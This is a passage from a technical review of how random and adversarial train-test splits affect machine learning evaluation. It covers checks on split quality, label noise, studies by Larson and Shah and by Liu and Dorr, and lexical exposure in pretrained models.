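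The comparison also favours DataSAIL because DataSAIL minimises L. The published LP-PDBBind split instead guarantees that no training protein is more than 50% identical to a protein in another part of the split. DataSAIL doesn't guarantee this, so a test protein can have a nearly identical protein in the training set even when L is low. Joeres and colleagues warn that their splits give overly pessimistic scores if the new data will resemble the training data.

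### What software does when no valid split exists

Some programs return a split even when they can't make the kind the user asked for. Suppose a researcher uses splytters to hold out 30% of 1,000 texts by cluster, but the clustering method puts all the texts in one cluster. Keeping that cluster whole would leave either the training or the test set empty. According to the documentation, the function issues a warning and returns an ordinary random sample of exactly the requested size, with 700 training and 300 test texts. A researcher who misses the warning will report a random-split score as an adversarial one, and may conclude that the model handles unfamiliar text well.

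This fallback applies only when the training or test set would otherwise be empty. The default rule fills the training set with the largest clusters until it reaches its target size. If one cluster holds 95% of the texts, the training set gets that 95% and the test set gets the other 5%, without any warning.

Another function in the library, which builds cross-validation folds from clusters, raises an error if there are fewer clusters than folds. The function that cuts a similarity graph falls back on a random split if its computation fails, and warns that the result is "NOT adversarial". Another library, pandas_streaming, keeps examples with connected identifiers together and defines a special error for imbalanced splits.

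An error is safer than a warning, especially in an experiment on hundreds of datasets, where nobody reads every message. In Python, the line `warnings.simplefilter("error")` turns warnings into errors. The researcher can also save the group of every example, check that the test set has the intended size, and count the groups that appear in both the training and test sets.

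## Checking that the two sides differ and that the difference matters

A nearest-neighbour split never triggers such a warning or error, because every example has nearest neighbours. If sentence lengths ranged evenly from 0 to 100 words, with no gap or cluster anywhere, the method of Søgaard and colleagues would still hold out a tenth of the sentences. It would do the same if the embeddings were random numbers. Getting a split back is therefore no evidence that a dataset supports one. Four checks help:

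1. Compute a divergence between the two sides and compare it with the divergences of many random splits.
2. Train a classifier to tell training examples from test examples.
3. Compare label shares and lengths.
4. Repeat all this with other random seeds.

These checks show whether the two sides differ. Whether the difference matters depends on what happens to the model's score.

### Divergence compared with random splits

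Even a random split has a divergence above zero, because two finite samples never match exactly. With 1,000 sentences of evenly spread length, a random test set of 100 has a Wasserstein distance of about 3.3 words from the training set on average, and seldom more than 8. To judge a split, a researcher computes its divergence and those of N random splits of the same size. If b of the random splits have a divergence at least as large, the p-value is:

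p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

With 99 random splits, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A tiny dataset can't produce convincing evidence, however many random splits are drawn. The six sentence lengths used earlier allow only 15 test sets of two, so even the most different one has a 1 in 15 chance of being picked at random, and no split can have a true p-value below about 0.07.

Ghosh, Karmakar and colleagues (2022), in *MDAS*, built a test of this kind on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example x lies from the average μ of the other side:

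Δ² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, Δ is the distance in standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 words, a sentence 20 words longer than the other side's average has a Δ² of 4. The score combines the average Δ² in both directions, and rescaling a feature doesn't change it. But Σ must be invertible, so embeddings of 768 numbers require at least 770 examples. Ghosh and colleagues want to detect unlucky random splits, so for them a small p-value signals a problem, whereas a researcher building an adversarial split hopes for one.

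In a large dataset, almost any difference is statistically significant. With 100,000 sentences instead of 1,000, the average distance for a random split shrinks to about 0.33 words. A split with a distance of one word would then differ clearly from a random one, although one word hardly matters. It is therefore better to report the divergence next to the random average than to report the p-value alone.

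The evenly spread lengths also pass this check, because a neighbourhood in the middle of the range has a distance of 25 words, far above 3.3. The `split_report` function in splytters therefore also gives the average distance from a test example to its nearest training example, which would be only 2.5 words here.

### A classifier that tells training from test

For the second check, the researcher labels every training example 0 and every test example 1, then trains a classifier on part of this data and scores the rest. Cross-validation gives every example a score. Accuracy is a poor summary here because, if the test set holds 10% of the data, a classifier that always answers "training" is right 90% of the time.

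The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen test example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen training example. A value of 0.5 means the classifier separates the two sides no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. With 100 test and 900 training examples, chance gives values between roughly 0.44 and 0.56, so random splits are a useful comparison for the AUC too.

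The result depends on the classifier. If the test set contains the sentences of 45 to 55 words and length is the only feature, a linear classifier gets an AUC of about 0.5, because it can only learn that test sentences are longer or that they are shorter. A decision tree can learn both length limits and reach almost 1. The version in splytters uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

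The two sides can also be close together despite a high AUC. If the data is split at a length threshold and length is among the features, a classifier can always reach an AUC of 1, even when the longest training sentence has 49 words and most test sentences have 50. The AUC measures how reliably the sides can be separated, and a divergence such as the Wasserstein distance measures how far apart they are, so it makes sense to report both.

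### Labels, lengths and seeds

Label shares need a separate comparison because both measures above usually use only the inputs. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sides' label shares is a number from 0 to 1. It is 0.9 for the customer messages in an earlier section, where all complaints were in the test set, and would be about 0.04 for a random split of the same size.

When a model predicts a number instead of a label, the spread of the true values in the test set matters too. Larson and Shah predicted people's ages from photographs. One adversarial method produced test sets in which ages had a standard deviation of 14.5 years, compared with 23.9 on random splits. The correlation between predicted and true age fell by 46.8 points, but a narrower range of ages lowers the correlation even if the predictions are just as close. They therefore report the average error, which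 rose by 47%.

Some labels are too fine-grained for a split to balance. In another of their experiments, a model labeled each small patch of a photograph with the object it belonged to. Holding out clusters of photographs reduced its score from 75.5 to 23.2. Part of this drop occurred because the model had few training examples of many of the test objects: 70% of the object patches in the test set belonged to classes that made up less than 0.5% of the object patches in training.

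Comparing lengths is the cheapest check and often the most revealing, since many features are related to length.

Repeating a split with several seeds shows how much the results depend on chance, but only if the seed affects the split. According to the splytters documentation, several of its methods ignore the seed, including those that hold out the examples farthest from the average or the most isolated ones. Ten seeds then give ten identical test sets, so the lack of variation is not evidence of stability. For such methods, one can split a new random 90% of the dataset each time. With the splytters cluster method, test sets from different seeds can range from nearly identical to almost completely different.

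### An overlap that chance would also produce

Liu and Prud'hommeaux used a different check on the word lists described earlier. They made adversarial splits with 40% of the words in the test set and compared these test sets with those of their random splits. The average overlap was around 50% or lower in most settings, which they took as evidence that the adversarial splits were reasonably different from the random ones and that the datasets could therefore be split adversarially.

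They don't give the formula for this comparison. In their regressions, word overlap is the share of words in the test set that also occur in the training set. For two test sets, it would be the share of words in one that also occur in the other.

Suppose the dataset has 500 distinct words, and the adversarial test set and an independent random test set each hold 200 of them. Each adversarial word has a 40% chance of also being in the random test set, so the expected overlap is 0.4 × 200 = 80 words, or 40% of the adversarial test set. The standard deviation is only 2.7 percentage points.

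However the adversarial words were chosen, a random test set would share about 40% of them. This is true of the longest words, a tight cluster or another random sample, so an overlap near 40% can't show whether a split is adversarial. If overlap were instead measured as the shared words divided by all the words in either test set, chance would give 25%, and an overlap of 50% would mean that the two test sets were unusually similar.

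Half of their settings used sampling with replacement, so a word could occur several times in a dataset. A word with c copies misses the random test set with a probability of about 0.6^c, so repeated words are more likely to be in both test sets. If a dataset of N words comes from T distinct words that are all equally likely, and every copy counts, the expected overlap is about:

1 − 0.6 · e^(−0.4 · N / T)

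| Language | Distinct words available | Dataset size | Expected overlap with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 95,922 | 500 | 40% |
| Finnish | 1,835 | 500 | 46% |
| Zulu | 10,040 | 4,000 | 49% |
| Wixarika | 1,350 | 1,000 | 55% |
| Yorem Nokki | 1,050 | 1,000 | 59% |

By this formula, chance alone would give an overlap of 53% or less in 74 of the 82 settings. Counting each distinct word once would lower the figures somewhat. The overlaps Liu and Prud'hommeaux report are about what one would expect from any test set of that size.

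Their adversarial splits may still have been good. F1 scores averaged 17.85 points lower than on random splits for Zulu and 6.75 points lower for Russian, which is much better evidence of a difference. (They write that they ran these splits for Persian and Russian, so one of the language names is probably a mistake.) They could also have compared the Wasserstein distance between the two sides with the distance for the random splits they already had.

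### How much harder the splits are

Larson and Shah ran the broadest comparison of splitting methods so far. They embedded each text with a frozen encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top. They put 70% of the examples in the training set and averaged the results over ten seeds. When a method didn't use labels, they applied it to each class separately so that both sides had the same label proportions.

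The five text classification datasets cover question types (TREC), film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News), requests to a digital assistant (CLINC-150) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). The first row of the table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) on random splits. The other rows give the drop from that baseline in percentage points.

| Test set | TREC | SST-2 | AG News | CLINC-150 | DBpedia |
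|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (accuracy) | 87.2 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| Farthest from the average | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| One side of a graph cut | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Most isolated | 20.3 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Whole clusters | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outliers | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Discrepancy maximised | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
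| Minority labels and their neighbours | 34.1 | 10.5 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Near a classifier's boundary | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

The largest drop in accuracy is 36.1 points. The method that produces the hardest split differs between datasets, but the methods rank similarly overall, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. Two control methods, which should behave like random splits, changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points, so the drops aren't noise.

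A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. When Larson and Shah varied the number of clusters for the minority-label method from 5 to 200, the drop it produced changed by a median of 15.9 points across 12 text, image and audio datasets. The experiment may exaggerate the drops, because the classifier used the same embeddings that determined the splits, though they were reduced to 128 dimensions for the splitting. Züfle and colleagues had found that splits based on a model's embeddings are usually slightly harder for that model than for other models.

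### Different but no harder

The SST-2 split mentioned earlier, with mostly short sentences in training and mostly long ones in the test set, is the clearest case of a difference that doesn't matter. The graph-cut method produced it by linking similar sentences and then dividing the data so that, as far as possible, similar sentences stayed on the same side. The AUC was 0.995, but sentiment accuracy did not fall (a drop of 0.0 points).

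Larson and Shah explain that their classifier was about equally accurate on short and long sentences. Words like "dull" and "moving" occur in both, so a classifier can learn them from short sentences and use them on long ones. The dataset contains harder regions, since holding out the sentences farthest from the average reduced accuracy to about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Anyone relying on the AUC would have expected the graph cut to be a severe test. Larson and Shah recommend reporting both how dissimilar the two sides are and the accuracy on each split.

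Maximising the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure used by Napoli and White, also had almost no effect on several datasets, but probably for another reason. By default, the splytters version starts from a random split and tries 500 swaps of a training example with a test example, keeping each swap that increases the discrepancy. Larson and Shah don't give their settings, but if they kept this default and ran the search on each class separately, it would have had much less effect on large classes. The table lists the nine datasets whose classes are about equal in size.

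| Dataset | Examples per class | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4,000 | 0.0 |
| AG News | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,200 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,200 | 1.7 |
| DBpedia | 600 | 1.1 |
| CLINC-150 | 150 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 120 | 13.8 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | about 100 | 11.3 |
| ESC-50 | 40 | 21.2 |

The pattern fits this explanation well. In SST-2, each class has 1,200 test examples, so 500 attempted swaps would leave most of the random test set in place even if they all succeeded. In ESC-50, each class has only 12, so 500 attempts are plenty. The small drops therefore probably reflect an unfinished search and aren't good evidence against the discrepancy as a measure. Comparing the discrepancy with that of random splits would have shown this before any training. The library also offers Napoli and White's clustering algorithm, which doesn't depend on random swaps.

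### Fine-tuned document models

A frozen encoder can't adapt to the training set, so Larson and Shah also fine-tuned two whole models on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letters, invoices and resumes. ResNet-50 uses only the page image, while LayoutLMv3 also uses the text and layout. Larson and Shah built the splits from the embeddings of another model, CLIP, and held out about 20% of each category.

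| Test set | ResNet-50 | LayoutLMv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random (accuracy) | 90.6 | 94.9 |
| Farthest from the average (drop) | 19.9 | 11.9 |
| Whole clusters (drop) | 24.3 | 14.9 |
| Near neighbours of training pages (drop) | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Closest to the average (drop) | −4.1 | −2.1 |

Fine-tuning evidently doesn't remove the effect, even when the embeddings come from a different model. LayoutLMv3 lost fewer points than ResNet-50, but it had fewer errors to begin with. On whole clusters, its error rate rose from 5.1% to 20.0%, a factor of 3.9, while ResNet-50's rose from 9.4% to 33.7%, a factor of 3.6. By that measure, the extra text and layout didn't make LayoutLMv3 more robust.

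Each model was trained only once on most splits, but with three seeds on the cluster split. ResNet-50 lost 22.6 to 25.5 points, and LayoutLMv3 lost 14.0 to 16.2. Clusters were harder than distant examples here, the reverse of the usual order with frozen encoders.

### Hard because the data are bad

A split can also lower the score for the wrong reason. Methods that hold out unusual examples will hold out wrong labels, cut-off texts and scanning errors along with rare but valid cases. Even a few odd examples can lower the score. Ghosh and colleagues predicted the weight of 4,177 abalone from their height. The fit on the test set was good when two outliers were both in the training set, and much worse when one was in the test set.

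Wrong labels are a particular risk for methods that select examples whose label is uncommon among their neighbours. Suppose 5% of a dataset is mislabelled. If 90% of the mislabelled examples disagree with their cluster's main label, and 8% of the correctly labelled ones do too, then 37% of the examples that disagree are mislabelled. A test set made of the examples that disagree would count many correct answers as errors.

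RVL-CDIP has this problem on a large scale. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 documents against written criteria and found that about 10.5% had wrong labels. The rate was 1.5% for resumes and 31.3% for letters. Each category has 25,000 documents, so nearly 8,000 of the "letters" are mislabelled. A split that holds out the 5,000 "letters" least like the others could, in the worst case, put no real letters in the test set.

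Wrong labels can also affect the results of fine-tuned models. On the random split, LayoutLMv3 disagreed with only about 5% of the labels. If about 10.5% of the labels in that test set were wrong, the model must have reproduced at least half of the wrong ones. It may have learned systematic mistakes or copied labels from near-duplicates, since Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the documents in the standard test set have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. A cluster split tends to keep near-duplicates together, so the model can no longer copy their labels. Part of the 14.9-point drop may come from this rather than from unfamiliar documents. Larson and Shah don't report how many of the held-out documents have wrong labels, but somebody could count them using the annotations Larson and Leach released.

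For a dataset without such an audit, a small relabelling exercise can detect the problem:

1. Draw 100 random examples from the hard test set and 100 from the training set.
2. Mix them, and hide both the original labels and the side each example came from.
3. Have someone who knows the task label them, with options for "unclear" and "damaged".
4. Compare how often the new labels differ from the old ones on each side.

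If the rates are 25% and 10%, the difference is 15 points with a standard error of about 5, which is enough to conclude that the split has collected bad labels. The sample must be random, because relabelling only the examples the model got wrong can only raise its score.

The result also limits how much of the drop wrong labels can explain. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% on a random split to 80% on an adversarial one, and 12% of the adversarial test labels are wrong. Wrong labels can then account for at most 12 of the 15 points, because each can cause at most one correct prediction to be marked wrong.

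Software can help you choose which examples to read first. One function in splytters ranks examples by the share of their five nearest neighbours that have a different label. Many of the top-ranked examples will be mislabelled, but others will just be difficult, so a person still has to judge which are which.

Another check requires retraining but no relabelling. The researcher trains a model on a random split of the same size and scores it only on the test examples that the two splits share. This model has trained on many examples similar to these. If it does much better on them than the model trained on the adversarial split, the missing training data caused much of the drop. If it does just as badly, the examples are hard in themselves, likely because of bad labels or damaged inputs.

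Unusual examples shouldn't be deleted just because models get them wrong. Larson and Shah point out that such examples may come from underrepresented groups, dialects or types of document. A wrong label needs correcting and an unreadable page can be removed, but a correctly labelled sentence in a rare dialect is the kind of example an adversarial split should include.

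## Which kind of split best predicts scores on new data

A split can pass every check in the previous section and still give a score far from the one the model will get on new data. The only way to find out is to test the model on a new sample, and studies that did so disagree about which kind of split predicts best. Søgaard and colleagues found that adversarial splits gave the scores closest to those on new data, and they recommended biased splits to anyone without a new sample. Liu and Dorr found random splits more reliable. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study used as new data.

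### Nineteen languages

Liu and Dorr studied programs that divide words into morphemes, in 19 languages from ten families. Ten of the languages are indigenous or endangered. The word lists range from 595 words for Hupa, a language of Northern California, to 10,040 for Zulu. Each experiment had four steps:

1. Keep one copy of every word, because a program could simply look up the answer for a word it had trained on.
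2. Set aside 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the words as a new sample, chosen either at random or adversarially.
3. Split the remaining words 9:1 into training and test sets, three times at random and three times adversarially.
4. Train the models on each training set, then score them on the test set and the new sample.

The English data has 1,686 words, so a 30% new sample takes 506 and leaves 1,062 for training and 118 for testing. Liu and Dorr drew ten new samples of each size and kind, for 11,400 splits in total. For the adversarial choices, they tried to maximize the Wasserstein distance between the morphemes on the two sides.

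They compared four models. The CRF labels each letter as the beginning, middle or end of a morpheme, using the letters around it. The other three are an LSTM, a Transformer and a much smaller Transformer. These neural networks copy the word letter by letter and insert an exclamation mark at each morpheme boundary. The table gives average F1 scores over the 19 languages. Its middle columns come from the experiments with random new samples, and its last two come from the experiments with adversarial ones.

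| Model | Split | Test set | Random new sample | Test set | Adversarial new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | Random | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| CRF | Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Small Transformer | Random | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Small Transformer | Adversarial | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| LSTM | Random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
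| Transformer | Random | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Transformer | Adversarial | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

When the new samples were random, random splits predicted every model's score to two decimal places, and adversarial splits underestimated it by 0.03 to 0.08. When the new samples were adversarial, both kinds of split overestimated the score, by an average of 0.15 for random splits and 0.09 for adversarial ones.

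### Why random splits predicted random samples

The near-perfect result for random splits follows from the design. Suppose we shuffle the English words, take 506 as the new sample and 118 as the test set, and train a model on the rest. Each word is as likely as any other to land in the new sample, and the same is true of the test set. A model's expected score is therefore the same on both, whatever the model or language, and a large difference would have suggested a bug.

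Each adversarial new sample is a group of similar words removed before the split. A random test set drawn from the remaining words can't include that group, so its score is too high. An adversarial test set is also a group of similar words missing from the training data, so it poses much the same problem. The design also partly explains this result, because the test sets and the new samples were chosen with the same method.

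Adversarial splits still overestimated scores on new samples by 0.09, probably because their test sets were smaller, averaging 7% of a language's words compared with 30% for the new samples. The members of a larger group tend to be farther from the nearest training example, as the sentence lengths in an earlier section showed.

The average gaps of 0.15 and 0.09 are poor guides to the gap in any single case, partly because languages differ so much. With random splits, the CRF's score in Indonesian fell from 0.90 on random new samples to 0.60 on adversarial ones, but in Turkish it fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. Scores also varied much more within each language on adversarial new samples. The same CRF's standard deviation was 0.05 to 0.20 on these, depending on the language, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 on random new samples.

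### The model that goes into use

Liu and Dorr compare each model's test score with the same model's score on the new sample. But a developer who has finished testing can retrain the model on all the data before releasing it. What matters then is how well the split's score predicts the performance of the final model. The error of that prediction has two parts:

test score − final model's new score = (test score − split model's new score) + (split model's new score − final model's new score)

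The split model is the one trained only on the training side of the split. The first part of the error is the gap that Liu and Dorr report. The second part is usually negative for an adversarial split, because the split model's training data lacks a whole region that the final model's training data includes.

Liu and Dorr didn't train final models on all the data, but the models from random splits are a reasonable substitute, because they trained on the same number of words as the models from adversarial splits, without a region missing. For the CRF on adversarial new samples, the adversarial split's error is then (0.67 − 0.59) + (0.59 − 0.65) = 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02. The two errors nearly cancel because the test set was too easy, which raised the estimate by 0.08, but the model was also worse than the final one would be, which lowered it by 0.06.

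The table gives this error averaged over the four models. A plus sign means that the split's score was too high.

| Split | Random new samples | Adversarial new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Adversarial | −0.07 | +0.03 |

Each kind of split predicts scores more accurately than the other when the new data resemble its test set. On adversarial new samples, the adversarial splits did considerably better than you would expect from Liu and Dorr's average gap of 0.09. A model trained on all the remaining words would have 11% more training data and probably score slightly higher, which would reduce the +0.03 further. However, the cancellation is partly luck and could fail with a larger test set or a different task.

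### Adversarial scores and common new words

An earlier experiment on the same task also shows that a low adversarial score can be far from performance on new words. Liu and Prud'hommeaux's F1 scores were 17.85 points lower on adversarial splits than on random ones in Zulu, and 6.75 points lower in Russian.

They then tested the models from both kinds of split on the same new test sets, drawn at random from words outside each dataset. The differences were much smaller. The largest average difference was about 7 points, with small datasets. Training on the adversarial side therefore explains well under half of the 17.85-point drop in Zulu. Most of the drop came from the choice of test words.

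Random splits predicted the scores on these new words well, as expected when the new words come from the same list. In one Russian setting with 2,000 words, the best model averaged 75.54 on random splits and between 75.30 and 75.41 on new test sets of four sizes.

Liu and Prud'hommeaux recommend random sampling for realistic estimates. One of their two reasons is that average scores were similar across new test sets of different sizes. They add that this was true of models from both random and adversarial splits, so it doesn't favor either kind.

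### What counts as new data

Some users do have new data from the same pool as their annotated data. Suppose linguists have a list of 10,000 words in an endangered language, divide a random 1,000 of them into morphemes by hand, and want a program to do the other 9,000. Those 9,000 words are also a random sample of the list, so a random split of the 1,000 is the right test. If the linguists had annotated words from the easiest chapter of a grammar book, the remaining words would differ from the annotated ones, and a random split would probably overestimate the program's score on them.

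The new samples in the 2021 experiment came from outside the pool, so neither a random nor an adversarial split was guaranteed to predict the scores on them. Søgaard and colleagues tested a newspaper tagger on articles from another news agency, for example, and an emoji classifier on tweets from a later day. On the three tasks with later data, the standard split best predicted the new score for headlines, the random split for emojis and the adversarial split for news. Adversarial splits did best on average, but that average depends heavily on two probing tasks.

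Liu and Dorr agree that data from another domain would have made better new samples, but they couldn't find any for these languages. Hupa might have allowed a small test of this kind. Its word list combines archival collections from the 1880s to the 1950s with words from current fieldwork with an elder. If the source of each word was recorded, one could train a model on the archives and test it on the fieldwork. With only 595 words the result would be imprecise, but the test would be closer to how linguists would use such a model.

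Later data differ from a random test set in other fields too. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of tabular data (rows and columns), compares models on random test sets and on test sets from a later period. On the later test sets, scores generally vary more between training runs, most clearly for datasets about house prices, delivery times and online shopping offers. The ranking of the models also changes. According to the paper, the random splits common in existing benchmarks could give overly optimistic estimates.

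A new sample also has to be large enough. In the Russian setting above, scores ranged from 57.44 to 90.46 on new test sets of 50 words, and from 70.62 to 79.36 on sets of 1,000 words. These are the extremes of about 25,000 scores, so a typical deviation is much smaller, perhaps 4 points with 50 words and 1 point with 1,000. But an error of 4 points is still larger than many of the differences between splits that researchers want to measure.

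### Estimating a score

The studies also mix several purposes. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, which Søgaard co-wrote five years after the paper on random splits, reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024. It lists the choice between random and adversarial tests among 22 recurring concerns and concludes that there is "no one right answer". The checklists for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and for the conferences of the ACL (Association for Computational Linguistics) cover the details of the train-test split, but according to the review, neither has an item on the choice between random and adversarial tests.

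The evidence favours estimating scores with the split that best imitates the new data. If the new data come from the same pool as the existing dataset, that is a random split, and an adversarial split will usually give a score that is too low. If the new data will be later, longer or from other sources, it is better to hold out the newest examples, the longest ones or whole sources.

A researcher who has unlabelled examples of the new data can measure how far they are from the existing data and look for a split whose training and test sets are about as far apart. The direction of the difference matters too. If the existing sentences average 20 words and the new ones average 30, a test set averaging 10 words would be about the right distance from the training data, but it would test the model on short sentences instead of long ones.

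The score on new data can be worse than both the random score and the adversarial score, so the two aren't a safe range to report when nothing is known about the new data. On Liu and Dorr's adversarial new samples, all four models scored slightly below that range, even after training on random splits. In the 2021 experiment, the score on new data was worse than on the adversarial split for four of the seven tasks.

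### Ranking models

A split can give the wrong scores and still rank models correctly if the error is about the same for each model. Liu and Dorr therefore also checked how often the four models ranked the same on the test set as on the new sample.

| New samples | Same ranking, random splits | Same ranking, adversarial splits | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.47% | 90.26% | 1.21 |
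| Adversarial | 78.67% | 75.79% | 2.88 |

They conclude that random splits give more reliable rankings, but they report no significance test and the differences are small. Each percentage covers 2,850 cases. If the cases were independent, the 1.21-point difference would be about 1.6 standard errors and the 2.88-point difference about 2.6. They aren't independent, because three splits share each new sample and all the samples for a language come from one word list. The evidence for random splits is therefore weak when the new samples are random and somewhat stronger when they are adversarial.

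The best model would also have been easy to identify with almost any sensible split. When the new samples were random, the CRF was usually best in every language, and on average it led the next model by about 0.12. The full-size Transformer was usually last. All the networks ran with default settings, and a Transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers is large for a list of about a thousand words.

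Only the order of the LSTM and the small Transformer was in doubt. Liu and Dorr counted both orders as the same ranking because the scores were so close, which removed the most informative part of the comparison. On random new samples, the small Transformer did slightly better on average. It was also ahead on random test sets, but the LSTM was ahead by 0.03 on adversarial test sets. On adversarial new samples, the two models from random splits both scored 0.52. The LSTM and the small Transformer were also level on adversarial test sets, but the small Transformer was ahead by 0.03 on random test sets. For this pair, each kind of split again correctly predicted how the models would compare on new data that resembled its own test set.

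When several models are close, even random splits can't reliably rank them with little data. In the Russian setting, Liu and Prud'hommeaux compared seven models, five of which had average scores within 0.7 points of each other. The sequence-to-sequence network was best on their first dataset but on only six of all 50. The full ranking from the first dataset held for only one of the 50, which must be the first dataset. Repeating the comparison on several datasets or splits is more useful here than looking for a better kind of split.

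Other work supports using shifted data to choose between models that will face a shift in their data. One reason is that in the 2021 experiment, a tagger without a CRF layer did better than one with it on new articles but worse on random splits. Napoli and White found that development sets made from clusters helped them choose better settings for images and sound recordings from new sources. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* creates a development set by altering the training images in many ways, instead of holding out existing examples. Choosing a method with this set rather than an ordinary development set improved accuracy by 15.4% in relative terms, but choosing a learning rate with it gained only 1.6%.

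In econometrics, *Cross-Validation for Clustered Regression* (Hansen, 2025) shows that ordinary cross-validation is inappropriate for choosing between regression models when observations within a group are correlated. The paper contrasts this method with leaving out whole groups.

A random split is a reasonable default for ranking models if the new data come from the same pool. Otherwise, the split should imitate the expected change, whether the goal is to rank models or estimate their scores. There is little support for ranking models with an arbitrary adversarial split, because it may favour models that perform well under a change that will never happen.

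### Finding weaknesses

A split meant to expose weaknesses only has to show that a model does worse on some identifiable kind of example, which it can do without predicting anything. Biased splits are clearly better than random ones at exposing weaknesses, because a random test set averages over every kind of example. In the speech study, random splits hid how much the error rate varied between speakers.

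One biased split isn't enough, because a split that is hard for one task can be easy for another. Larson and Shah found this when they extended their comparison beyond classification to recognizing names in news text (CoNLL-2003) and predicting how similar two sentences are (STS-B).

| Test set | F1 for names (drop in points) | Error in predicted similarity (ratio to random) |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the average | 14.1 | 1.49 |
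| Whole clusters | 11.6 | 1.06 |
| Most isolated | 9.5 | 1.06 |
| Outliers | 8.5 | 1.07 |
| One side of a graph cut | 1.0 | 1.06 |

The graph cut was among the hardest splits for classifying texts but barely affected the recognition of names. Holding out whole clusters made names much harder to find but increased the error in predicted similarity by only 6%. Larson and Shah therefore recommend testing with more than one method. When demographic information is available, they also advise checking how the groups are distributed between the training and test sets and reporting accuracy for each group. An adversarial split can put most of one group in the test set, so a low score may mean that the model had too few training examples of that group.

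Their experiments don't include new samples, so we can't tell from the drops which split best predicts performance in use. The drops can still help developers find a model's weaknesses. If it does badly on isolated examples, for instance, a developer can read those examples, collect more like them and test again.

### Training the model to be deployed

Liu and Dorr's other main finding is that models trained on random splits did better on new samples than models trained on adversarial splits, by 0.01 to 0.02 on random new samples and 0.04 to 0.07 on adversarial ones. They suggest that random splits may be especially useful when the new data are challenging. But this result is about training data and gives little evidence about which split is the better test. An adversarial split removes a whole region from the training set, so the model has less variety to learn from, but that model doesn't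 have to be the one deployed.

They support the finding with a regression for each language, in which random splits had a significant positive effect on F1 in 16 of the 19 languages and a negative one in Wixarika and German. The plain averages are better evidence, because the regression coefficients are hard to interpret. The one for Zulu is 1.90, although F1 can't exceed 1. This is possible because the effect of the split also depends on other variables in the regression, such as the share of morphemes that the two sides have in common, and the coefficient describes a case in which those variables are all zero. In Wixarika and German, every model's average score on new samples was at least as high with random splits, despite the negative coefficients.

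Larson and Shah advise using all of the data to train a model intended for deployment. An adversarial split tends to hold out rare dialects and unusual documents, which users may need the model to handle. A developer can choose the model and its settings using any suitable splits, then retrain it once on everything, including the test examples. This leaves no labelled data to test the final model, so the developer has to estimate its performance from the earlier splits. That estimate is often slightly too low, because the final model has more training data.

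If a developer holds some data out of training, for instance to choose settings, it matters which examples those are. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) argues that the examples closest in time to the new data are more valuable for training than for choosing a model. Its method therefore trains on the newest examples and uses the oldest as the development set. The development set is then about as far in time from the training set as the new data is, so both involve a similar amount of change. This improved performance about as much as using a random development set, but the standard deviation of the scores rose by only 17%, compared with 154% for the random set.

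## Splits for models pretrained on large corpora

The tabular models in those experiments learned only from the rows their developers gave them. A large language model has already been pretrained on much of the web before anyone splits a dataset for it. The split controls only the examples that the developer later uses to fine-tune the model or puts in the prompt. A held-out region can therefore be missing from those examples but present in the pretraining data.

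### Hedgehogs as subjects and objects

COGS, a dataset for translating sentences into logical formulas, tests whether a model can handle a word in a new position. The training set contains "hedgehog" once, as a subject, and the test set uses it as an object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". The split is a valid test for a model trained from scratch, but T5, a language model pretrained on a trillion tokens of web text, has almost certainly seen the word in both positions.

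Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, replaced such words with invented strings like "bahufowu", after checking that none occurred in T5's pretraining data. Accuracy fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extends the experiment and confirms that replacing the words hurts pretrained models but not models without pretraining.

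The drop has more than one possible cause, however. Accuracy also fell from 97% to between 70% and 78% on sentences that used the strings in the same position as in training, so T5 does worse on strange strings in any position. The original score did depend on pretraining, but the experiment doesn't show that it depended on pretraining text that used "hedgehog" as a grammatical object.

### Searching a training corpus for test items

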